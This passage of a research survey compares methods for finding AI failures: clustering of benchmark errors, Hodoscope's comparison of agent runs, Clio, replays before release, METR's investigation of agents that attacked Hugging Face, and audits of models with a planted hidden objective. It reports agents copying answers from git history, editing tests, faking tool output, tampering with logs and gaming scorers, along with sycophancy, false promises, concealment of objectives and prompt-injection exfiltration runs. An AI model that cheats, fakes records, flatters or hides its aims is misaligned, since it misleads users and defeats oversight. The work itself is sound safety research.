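| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% | 0.15 |
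| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% | 0.09 |

The silhouette score compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. Neither text nor outcomes gave well-separated clusters by this measure.

Clustering by outcomes grouped tasks from different benchmarks much more often than clustering by text did. But a random grouping would do so almost every time, because 50 tasks drawn at random would nearly always come from several benchmarks. The high percentages show that the clusters don't follow benchmark boundaries. Saban would need other evidence to show that the tasks in a cluster share a cause of failure.

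Part of that evidence comes from predicting the results of a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how badly the missing model did on them. With 50 tasks chosen to cover the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings). Tasks chosen at random gave 0.34, and tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks gave 0.64. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks gave 0.76, slightly better than the 0.74 from using the clusters. So the clusters capture something that carries over to new models, at least when few tasks are tested. However, the comparison favors the clusters somewhat, because it tests how well each method ranks those same clusters.

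### How far to trust the outcome clusters

The main version's low noise depends heavily on α. Noise is 3.0% when α is 0.1, but 20.3% when α is 0 and 23.7% when α is 0.3. According to *FailureScope*, Saban chose α by silhouette score, yet three other settings in the table score higher than his. The reported cluster counts are also hard to reconcile. An appendix reports 9 clusters before any are split, and the main text describes splitting only one cluster, into two, but the final total is 25.

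The treatment of missing results matters even more. With α still at 0.1, filling the gaps with zeros instead of model averages raises the silhouette from 0.119 to 0.774 and reduces the number of clusters from 25 to 10. More than half of the outcome entries were missing, so some of the structure may come from which models were run on which tests.

Saban also checked the silhouette score by shuffling each model's results across tasks while keeping the cluster assignments fixed. In 1,000 shuffles, the score never reached its original value. This confirms that models tend to fail the same tasks, but that would also happen if some tasks were harder than others. And because the clusters came from the original results, shuffling those results should lower the score.

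A more basic problem is that tasks that every model fails have the same signature, whatever the cause. If all six models in the earlier example gave in to the user and also got the tax question wrong, all three items would have the signature 111111. All four frontier models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, or two-thirds. Outcomes can separate these tasks only if the older models' results differ, so the clustering often has to separate them by their text. This may be why many of the published cluster names are subjects, such as anatomy, abstract algebra and business ethics.

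In a second experiment, Saban tested five models on 363 multi-turn conversation tasks and clustered the results by outcome alone, which produced six clusters with a silhouette of 0.92. The largest contains 162 tasks that every model failed, including problems with ambiguity, formatting and keeping track of several constraints. Another contains 42 tasks that every model passed. The signatures within each of these two clusters are practically identical, so the high silhouette is little evidence that the failures are alike.

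Outcome signatures are more informative when models disagree. One cluster has ten conversation tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 passed and the GPT and Claude models mostly failed. Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer could look for what the GPT and Claude models have in common. To detect sycophancy or dishonesty, the method would need models that differ in how often they misbehave and a grader that recognizes the misbehavior. It also needs every model to take the same test, which comparisons of agent populations in ordinary use do not require.

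### What happens when the grader is wrong

All four frontier models were marked as failing 836 tasks, but some of these failures may not be real. Of those tasks, 809 come from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP. MBPP consists of basic Python problems, and all four models were marked as failing 453 of its 500 tasks, compared with only 4 of 164 on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. On MMLU questions about business governance, the frontier models were marked as failing 93% to 100% of the time, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed only 7%. Saban scored the frontier models with his own checkers and took the results for older open models from a public leaderboard. A fault in his scoring probably best explains both patterns.

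If so, the faulty scores would affect up to 65% of the tasks that he clustered. *FailureScope* gives an example of a shared failure signature that groups MMLU knowledge questions with MBPP programming problems. Faulty scoring could produce such a group by making frontier models appear to fail both kinds of task. The cluster would then have a real common cause in the grader.

Wrong reference answers can also add false errors to a log. Human reviewers found that 93.6% of the questions generated by Huang and colleagues had a correct reference answer. If a grader marked a model wrong on 30% of such questions, including every question with a wrong reference, about a fifth of the recorded failures would come from wrong references. Training on those references would teach the model wrong answers.

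Saban's third experiment compares a language model judge's verdicts with a record of what the agents did. He gave three models a programming job that contained hidden instructions to send data out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 30 runs of each kind of attack, and the two GPT models did 90 each. The judge decided from the transcript whether the attack had succeeded, while the sandbox recorded whether the agent had run a network command. The first figure in each cell below is the attack's success rate according to the judge, and the second is the rate in the sandbox's record.

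| Kind of attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive load | 100% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
| Attack split into steps | 0% / 30% | 77% / 92% | 96% / 98% |
| Both | 0% / 13% | 66% / 70% | 81% / 58% |

In the cognitive-load runs, the agents wrote out the malicious script or described what it would do, but never ran it. The judge counted this as a successful attack in about 182 of 210 runs. Those cases make up nearly 40% of all the successes it reported. They could easily form a large, dense cluster in an error log because the transcripts are so similar. A developer who trusted the judge would then write training data to stop the models from running malicious scripts, which they hadn't done in these runs.

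The judge made the opposite mistake with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sandbox recorded network commands in about 13 of the model's 60 runs with split attacks, but the judge counted none of them as successful. An error log based on the judge's verdicts, rather than the sandbox's record, would leave out these runs, so no method of clustering that log could find them.

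## Observation of agents and assistants in use

Logs of real use contain failures that nobody planted and no benchmark tests for. Researchers who search these logs have no labels showing where the failures are, so they need a sign to look for, such as one model behaving unlike the rest or users becoming upset. The sign they choose largely determines which failures they find.

### Comparing one group of agent runs with others

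In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) look for misbehavior by agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line or a text editor. They compare groups of runs, such as runs of different models on one benchmark, or of one model on two versions of a task. A model that has found a way to cheat will probably take actions that the other models don't, so the comparison can reveal cheating that nobody thought to check for.

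The method has five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 describes each action, meaning one tool call and its result, in two short lines: what the agent did and why it seems to have done it.
2. An embedding model turns each description into 3,072 numbers.
3. A program places all the descriptions on a plane with t-SNE, a method that, like UMAP, tries to keep neighbors together.
4. For each group, the program estimates how densely its actions lie at each point of the plane and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
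5. A person looks at the regions where a group is overrepresented and reads some of the actions there.

With K groups, the difference for group g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ f_h(p)

where f is a group's estimated density and the sum runs over every other group h. Each density adds up to 1 over the plane, so a group doesn't stand out merely because it has more actions.

Hodoscope covers every action, so no grader has to pick out the errors first. It also removes much of the subject matter before embedding by instructing GPT-5.2 to leave out the names of libraries, files and functions. A search for a function definition should therefore get nearly the same description in Django, a web framework, as in SymPy, an algebra library.

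The descriptions lose other information too. GPT-5.2 receives one action at a time and is instructed not to summarize the content of successful output. If an agent reads a data file and later reports a figure that isn't in it, neither description is likely to show the discrepancy.

### A benchmark that contained its own answers

Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a software library after most of its code has been removed. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and noticed a cluster of actions that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. In these actions, the agent read the project's git history, which still contained the original code, and copied that code back.

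Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other four models lost two. Chance could explain part of a two-task drop in any one model but is less likely to explain a drop in all of them.

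About 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched a simple rule for detecting use of the git history. Programmers read git history all the time, so a single such action looks innocent. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognized the exploit once they described it. That was only one example, but it suggests that a judge that reads runs one by one could miss this kind of cheating. The difference between MiniMax-M2.5 and the other models exposed the copying.

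### How soon a reviewer reaches the failure

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list for each group. It starts with the action where the group is most overrepresented, then keeps choosing actions that are both overrepresented and far from those already on the list. Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the list the first confirmed case of misbehavior appeared, using Commit0 and two benchmarks with known problems:

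- ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the original, solvable ones. A confirmed case was an edit to a test file, which made up 1.1% of the actions.
- An early test of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, used outdated files that exposed the future fixes. The researchers compared iQuest with four other models. A confirmed case was a look at the git history, which made up 3.3% of iQuest's actions.

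The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case over ten trials, each using a random half of the data.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with two older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with the answers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
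| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Embedding the raw actions instead of the descriptions moved the first case on SWE-bench from position 3 to position 31, slightly worse than random. This is probably because raw actions are full of file and function names, so actions on the same codebase get similar embeddings. Replacing GPT-5.2 and the embedding model with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference, so what the description leaves out seems to matter more than the quality of the model that writes it.

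For the HDBSCAN row, Zhong and colleagues clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. They chose the minimum cluster size that worked best on each benchmark (128, 256 and 2), which a developer without the answers could not do. Even so, HDBSCAN did worse than random on SWE-bench. The ranking does not separate one-off oddities from habits that the target group repeats many times, because both can fit the other groups' clusters poorly.

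These positions make the search look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They count only the list for the group that misbehaved, and a reviewer of Commit0 would have 15 lists and no reason to start with the right one. Checking the top action on each list would still mean reading only 15 actions. A bigger problem is that the reviewer would have to recognize that something was wrong, whereas a program counted the confirmed cases by a fixed rule. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions contained an average of only 1.2 confirmed cases.

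### Where the comparison of groups fails

Comparing groups can reveal a misbehavior only if the groups differ in how often they do it. If every model in a comparison gives in to a user's objection in 3% of its actions, the density difference at that point of the map is about zero, however serious the behavior is. If a new model does it in 3% of its actions and the older ones never do, the region can stand out even if the conversations cover 40 subjects. Scatter across subjects is therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for error clustering, but habits that all models share become an obstacle.

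Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehavior in only one or a few runs may not form a visible region. A region that does stand out may reflect a harmless difference between models, such as how they prefer to debug code, and the method leaves a person to judge whether it is harmless.

Failures found this way can sometimes help a judge model find more. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of four judges. GPT-4o mini got better at telling cheating from honest runs, and its AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. GPT-5.4 mini got worse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The examples may have led it to look for those patterns and miss others, so adding known failures to a strong judge's instructions can be risky.

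### What averaging a whole run hides

Hodoscope embeds each action separately. Averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a run is simpler, but it weakens the signal from an unusual step. If one step out of ten lies a distance d from where an ordinary step would lie, the average moves by only d/10.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried this averaging with three standard anomaly detection methods. The best reached an F1 score of 0.69 and caught 57% of the anomalous runs. Labeling every run anomalous would have scored about 0.63 on the same data, so the averaged vectors were barely useful. Advani then trained a model that reads the steps in order and also checks whether they suit the task, and it scored 0.92. In a separate test, a model trained only to match plans to tasks scored 0.82 and one trained only on the usual sequence of steps scored 0.75, so both parts contributed.

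GPT-5 made the anomalies in this comparison by inserting one to three wrong steps into valid runs, such as a search for new apps while an agent was changing a phone plan. Misconduct in real use may fit the task much better. Advani also tested the trained model on two outside collections of failed runs, and it caught 86% of the runs in one and 92% in the other. Those collections contain no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

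### Topic clusters of ordinary conversations

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that clusters conversations by their summaries. Clio records several properties of each conversation, called facets, including its summary, language and number of turns. An analyst can color the map of clusters by another facet to see, for instance, which topics are most common in Japanese.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio identifies topics, but the test did not measure whether it identifies how an assistant behaved.

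Clustering with Clio has exposed real abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexual role-play. The signal in both cases was the number of accounts doing the same thing. Clustering worked well here because the requests shared a topic or a prompt structure, which a cross-topic failure lacks.

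Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers for harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where the two measures differed, the classifiers sometimes wrongly flagged harmless text, such as job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

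The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it cannot reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. It also uses cluster averages, which hide harm spread evenly across topics. Suppose 1% of the conversations in every cluster deserve a 5 and the rest deserve a 1. Every cluster then averages 1.04, and none stands out. If the conversations that deserve a 5 instead made up one of 100 equal-sized clusters, that cluster would average 5.

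The choice of questions also limits what Clio can find. The main question in the published analysis is what task the user wants the model to perform, and the answer would not cover flattery or false claims by the assistant. Anthropic could add a question about whether the assistant dropped a correct answer under pressure, but its staff would first have to suspect that this happens. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

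Much of the later use of Clio has also been to study what people do with the assistant. Anthropic ran it after launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections, mainly to look for unexpected misuse. According to an update to the web summary by Tamkin and colleagues, the tool has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude.

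### A sycophantic update that passed its tests

Unlike misuse, which begins with a user's request, sycophancy originates with the assistant. The best-documented case in real use is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

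Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests covering mathematics, programming, general chat and personality, with generally good results. It also let a small number of users try the new model, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

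The users' approval was poor evidence, since people may rate sycophantic answers highly. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The results it looked at in the trial included the same kind of ratings, so a bias toward agreement learned from ratings in training could also have improved the model's ratings in the trial.

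OpenAI found the problem during two days of monitoring after the release, which included feedback from users. It doesn't say which complaints or measurements were decisive. The change was strong and general, in a product with a very large number of users, but it still passed the tests. Clustering the errors from those tests would hardly have helped, because none of the tests counted agreement as an error. The only warning before release was the unease of experts who were not working from a list of known failures.

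### Users' reactions as a starting point

OpenAI later began searching its logs for conversations that had gone badly for the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system in which judge models look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether something ChatGPT did may have caused the change. The system clusters the problems only after the judges have diagnosed them. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

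In one conversation, the assistant promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated before the assistant admitted that it could not do the work. A judge could identify the false promises because the assistant's statements contradicted one another. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help until the user told it to stop. The offer was a fault only because the assistant repeated it.

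Neither failure is tied to a topic. A diagnosis such as "promised work it could not do" could apply to a conversation about taxes or travel, so clustering the diagnoses could group such cases together. But the search starts from users who become unhappy, so the judges have no reason to examine a conversation in which the user enjoys being flattered or never learns that a deadline was wrong. Sheahan reports that the judges also found some problems that users did not seem to notice, though only in conversations that had already drawn attention for another reason.

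The quality of the judge matters too. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the earlier OpenAI model o3 at finding problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than the still earlier o1.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers who wait for users to react learn of a failure only after users have encountered it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to test a new model on real conversations before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gave a fuller account in June 2026. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. They then run an automatic audit to find new kinds of misbehavior in the responses, and use judge models to estimate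 how often 20 known kinds occur. After the release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic to check how accurate the estimates were.

Ordinary safety tests often use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. These tests are a poor guide to how common a problem will be, and models can often identify them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from standard tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would therefore be less likely to behave well in a replay.

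The main discovery attributed to this method is "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for information. This could happen with any subject that involves a calculation, and the answer might well be correct, so a grader that checks only answers would accept it. The sign of the problem was a mismatch between the tool call and how the model presented it. The researchers already knew about the behavior when they ran the audit, so their conclusion that the audit would have found it before release is weaker evidence than an actual discovery. They know of no other new misbehavior in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

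The estimates of how often known problems would occur were often good but sometimes far off. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests with chosen prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did little better overall than assuming no change, with smaller errors in 11 of 20 categories. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as how tools behave.

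Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new misbehavior would have to be for the audit to find it. They assumed that the audit detects any kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 responses, and that there are no more than ten new kinds. A kind that occurs in 0.003% of responses would then very likely appear often enough to be detected. The audit could easily miss rarer failures, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

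The calculation depends on whether failures can be recognized as well as how often they occur. The shopping assistant with a 55% preference for its maker's brand would produce far more than ten biased recommendations in such a sample, but none could be identified as biased from the response alone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also warns that the method will not catch every new failure, and that some detection depends on models continuing to reason legibly.

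Replays provide two models' responses to the same conversation, which ordinary logs lack. A developer could embed the difference between the responses, as with matched prompts, and cluster the changes from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues did not try this, and it would again miss any behavior that the old and new models share.

### A motive shared by many agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

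Some of the agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, some looked for ways to alter their own logs, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that much of this activity had a common purpose, though clustering it by action could make it look like unrelated problems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were trying to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers.

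The motive was clear from the agents' own writing. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The agents often stated their aims explicitly, so a language model could sort the messages by purpose. An embedding of the reasoning could in principle have grouped them too, but METR's evidence comes from reading and classification rather than clustering.

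The search was difficult even with such explicit evidence. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the work to AI classifiers and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The classifiers made mistakes. One sweep found 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a tool's output but missed several cases the researchers knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Another found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier sweeps with looser criteria had put the share near 50%.

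The faked outputs also made parts of the record false. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command ran instead. An embedding of that step would represent something that did not happen. The cases METR found were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible elsewhere in the transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases.

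OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but METR analyzed only the roughly 1,200 that used the message board. The agreed scope ended on July 13 and excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigation therefore gives good evidence about why these agents acted as they did, but not about how many others would have done the same if they had found the board.

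### Why found failures can't show how many were missed

An incident enters the public record only if something exposes it and someone reports it. Because of this selection bias, failures that are easy to notice are overrepresented among the known ones. Suppose an assistant has 100 kinds of failure that are visible in a single transcript and 100 that are visible only when transcripts are compared. If its developer finds 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, the list of known failures will contain 80 kinds from the first and 5 from the second. About 94% of the listed kinds will be visible in a single transcript, although only half of all the kinds are.

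Better reporting would remove part of this bias. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A complete log would stop companies from disclosing only the incidents they choose, but it would still omit incidents that nobody noticed.

Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. Suppose one search finds 20 kinds, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the kinds that the first one did. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, there are 30 in total, and 5 remain undiscovered. But this estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Two searches in which language models read transcripts one at a time will tend to find the same failures and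 miss the same ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

Reviewers can also miss failures when they read a random sample. If a reviewer reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no case of some failure, its rate is probably below 0.1%, provided the reviewer would recognize every case. A reviewer who recognizes only one case in ten can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. Researchers can't determine this recognition rate from logs alone, but they can measure it by planting failures and counting how many the reviewer finds.

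## Audits of models with planted misbehavior: behavior, internals and training data compared

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a single objective in a model that produces dozens of different behaviors. Error clustering would probably handle this failure badly, because the behaviors have no subject or wording in common.

### One objective behind 52 habits

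The objective is to get high scores from the reward models used in training. Marks and colleagues made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, to numbers with a needless decimal place, and to answers that give a country's population whenever they mention the country. Fifteen of the mistakes are each about one coding language, and nine are each about one human language.

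They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. In the first, the model trained on invented documents, such as blog posts and paper abstracts, that described the 52 mistakes as the findings of an Oxford study. In the second, example answers and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit 47 of the mistakes. This stage also taught it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

The other five mistakes show whether the model learned a general objective or 47 separate habits. After training, the model exploited these five about 28 percentage points more often than before. In a model trained without the documents, the rate rose only from 17% to 20%. The model with the planted misbehavior also sometimes adopted a new preference after reading a news article that attributed the preference to reward models. It did so less often when the article attributed the preference to other groups, such as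 mathematicians.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a shorter account of the same study, points out that the only link between the 52 behaviors is the model's knowledge that reward models favor them. The linear model of embeddings assumed that dishonesty shifts every error in the same direction. An omelette recipe with chocolate, an overexcited answer in Portuguese and a poem that ends with a verse about itself probably don't share such a direction.

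Error clustering might still find some of these habits one at a time, since many occur in only one topic or language. The clusters would describe the habits accurately but not show why the model has them. Other habits would never enter an error log, because a grader has little reason to reject a correct answer that also mentions gold's atomic number.

### Four teams look for the cause

Four teams audited the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three of them received its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million pretraining sequences. One in 10,000 of these sequences was an invented document about reward models' mistakes. To win, a team had to attribute the model's behavior to these mistakes and list more than 90% of them. Listing them was easy once a team had found the documents.

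| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward model mistakes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd habits and prefilled answers, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Did not find the cause | More than 70 |

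The hours each team took are a poor guide to which tools work best. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, so the organizers split the team in two. Teams 1 and 2 had the same tools, yet one took about 20 times as many researcher-hours as the other. Team 3 reached the documents through a fictional name that happened to recur in them, although it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

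Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. The model's average rating of its own sycophancy, 8.5 out of 10, was a clue, but without training data the team could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each habit.

### Searching the training data with and without a query

Embedding search and clustering both compare texts by their embeddings, but only search starts from a query. Marks and colleagues tried both on the pretraining corpus.

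The search embedded a query and ranked the documents by similarity to it. For the query "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", an invented document ranked 20th. Team 1 had given the same sentence to the model and inspected almost 200 active SAE features before finding the right one, so a simple search would probably have been faster.

Descriptions of a habit often worked as queries too. "Always writing numbers with decimal places" ranked an invented document first, and "Recommending popular movies" ranked one 32nd. Examples of the habits usually failed as queries. A recipe for a chocolate omelette retrieves other recipes because its embedding mainly reflects its subject.

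Keyword search was less reliable. Half of the documents containing "AI model" were invented, but fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend" were.

Marks and colleagues clustered documents using part of the Clio method and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet name each cluster from ten samples. With 200 clusters, none was about reward model mistakes. With 1,000 clusters, one was, and its name described the documents correctly. With 5,000 clusters, two were about these mistakes.

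An auditor would thus have to read up to 1,000 cluster names, roughly a tenfold improvement over reading documents at random. Marks and colleagues conclude that clustering alone would not win the game. This may be too pessimistic, since a language model can read 1,000 names quickly, although it would still have to recognize the right one.

Clustering could find the training documents because they all discuss the same subject. The habits they caused are spread across recipes, poems, medical advice and code in 15 languages, so finding the documents is no evidence that clustering the model's answers would work. Clustering the documents also depends on the training data containing a written description of the cause.

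### Getting the model to reveal its objective

An auditor who can write the beginning of a model's answer can sometimes get the model to reveal information it usually withholds. Team 3 used this technique, called prefilling, to start answers with what looked like a private note about what not to mention. In 11% of samples, the model then mentioned reward models or training from human feedback. In 16%, it described specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The secrecy training had included attacks of this kind but evidently was not enough to stop them.

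Marks and colleagues also had the model write both sides of a conversation. The simulated user revealed information about reward model mistakes in 1.2% of transcripts, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. Having the model complete ordinary text about an assistant's strange behavior revealed this information more often, at 11.4%. Adding random noise to the activations revealed it in fewer than 1% of answers.

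These rates may be unrealistically high. Even without a prompt, the model mentioned the mistakes in 2.4% of samples, probably because so many of its training documents discussed them. A model that developed an objective without reading about it might mention it much less often.

### What activations add

SAE features revealed a connection between an odd recipe and reward model mistakes that embedding search missed. Marks and colleagues trained their SAE on the activations of the model under audit, whereas the SAE embeddings described earlier come from a separate reader model. While the model with planted misbehavior processed its recipe for an omelette with chocolate, a feature for reward model mistakes ranked 18th out of a million by total activity, so the activations evidently contained something about why the chocolate was there. When the researchers ranked features by how strongly they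 affected the recipe's wording, a feature of this kind came between 3rd and 8th. They chose the settings for this second test after seeing results, so it needs repeating on other models.

An auditor may be able to find a planted habit without first seeing an example of it. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward model mistakes. But Marks and colleagues thought of looking at this marker only after noticing one of these features, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

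Their SAE also had an advantage, because its training data included the invented documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by using an SAE trained only on generic text. It did not reliably help an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the same kind of model with planted misbehavior.

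A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the auditor doesn't have to decide what to ask. When a model with planted misbehavior added chocolate to a recipe, the describing model sometimes identified this as a known reward model bias. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the planted model's objective without access to training data.

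The tool mainly helped agents connect the habits to one cause, which topic clusters fail to do. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The describing model started as a copy of the planted model, so it already contained information about the invented study and may have used that instead of the activation. Its descriptions also contain false details, and a version trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did well without the tool.

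A more direct approach is to train language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles* with about a million examples, covering questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of nearby text. They then tested the oracles on interpreting models with secrets, which the training had not included.

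In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It could also identify that a model had been trained on risky financial advice by reading how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on an unrelated prompt.

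*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such tests can mislead, because an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. It would then reveal nothing that a reader couldn't learn from the transcript. This is less of a problem for the secret-word test, because the word never appears in the text.

As with embeddings, averaging over too much text can hide a signal in activations. A small informal experiment on an open replication of the reward model study, based on Llama 3.3 70B, compared 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, both responses answered the same prompt, but one concealed the model's objective and the other confessed it. When the experimenter averaged activations over the response alone, 43 SAE features were significantly more active during concealment. The effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation.

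That experiment doesn't show that the features detect an intention to hide something. Some of them also differed in the original Llama model, and one was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which an ordinary text classifier could also detect. The write-up also lists a feature as significant although its p-value is above the stated threshold.

### Automated audits of 56 models

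Testing on one model with planted misbehavior can't establish which audit methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, made by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, with four versions of each. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to create an emotional bond appear in many ordinary conversations. Other behaviors depend on the situation, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

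An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model by chatting with it, usually while also using one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, including chat alone, and ran each one 16 times per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
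| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
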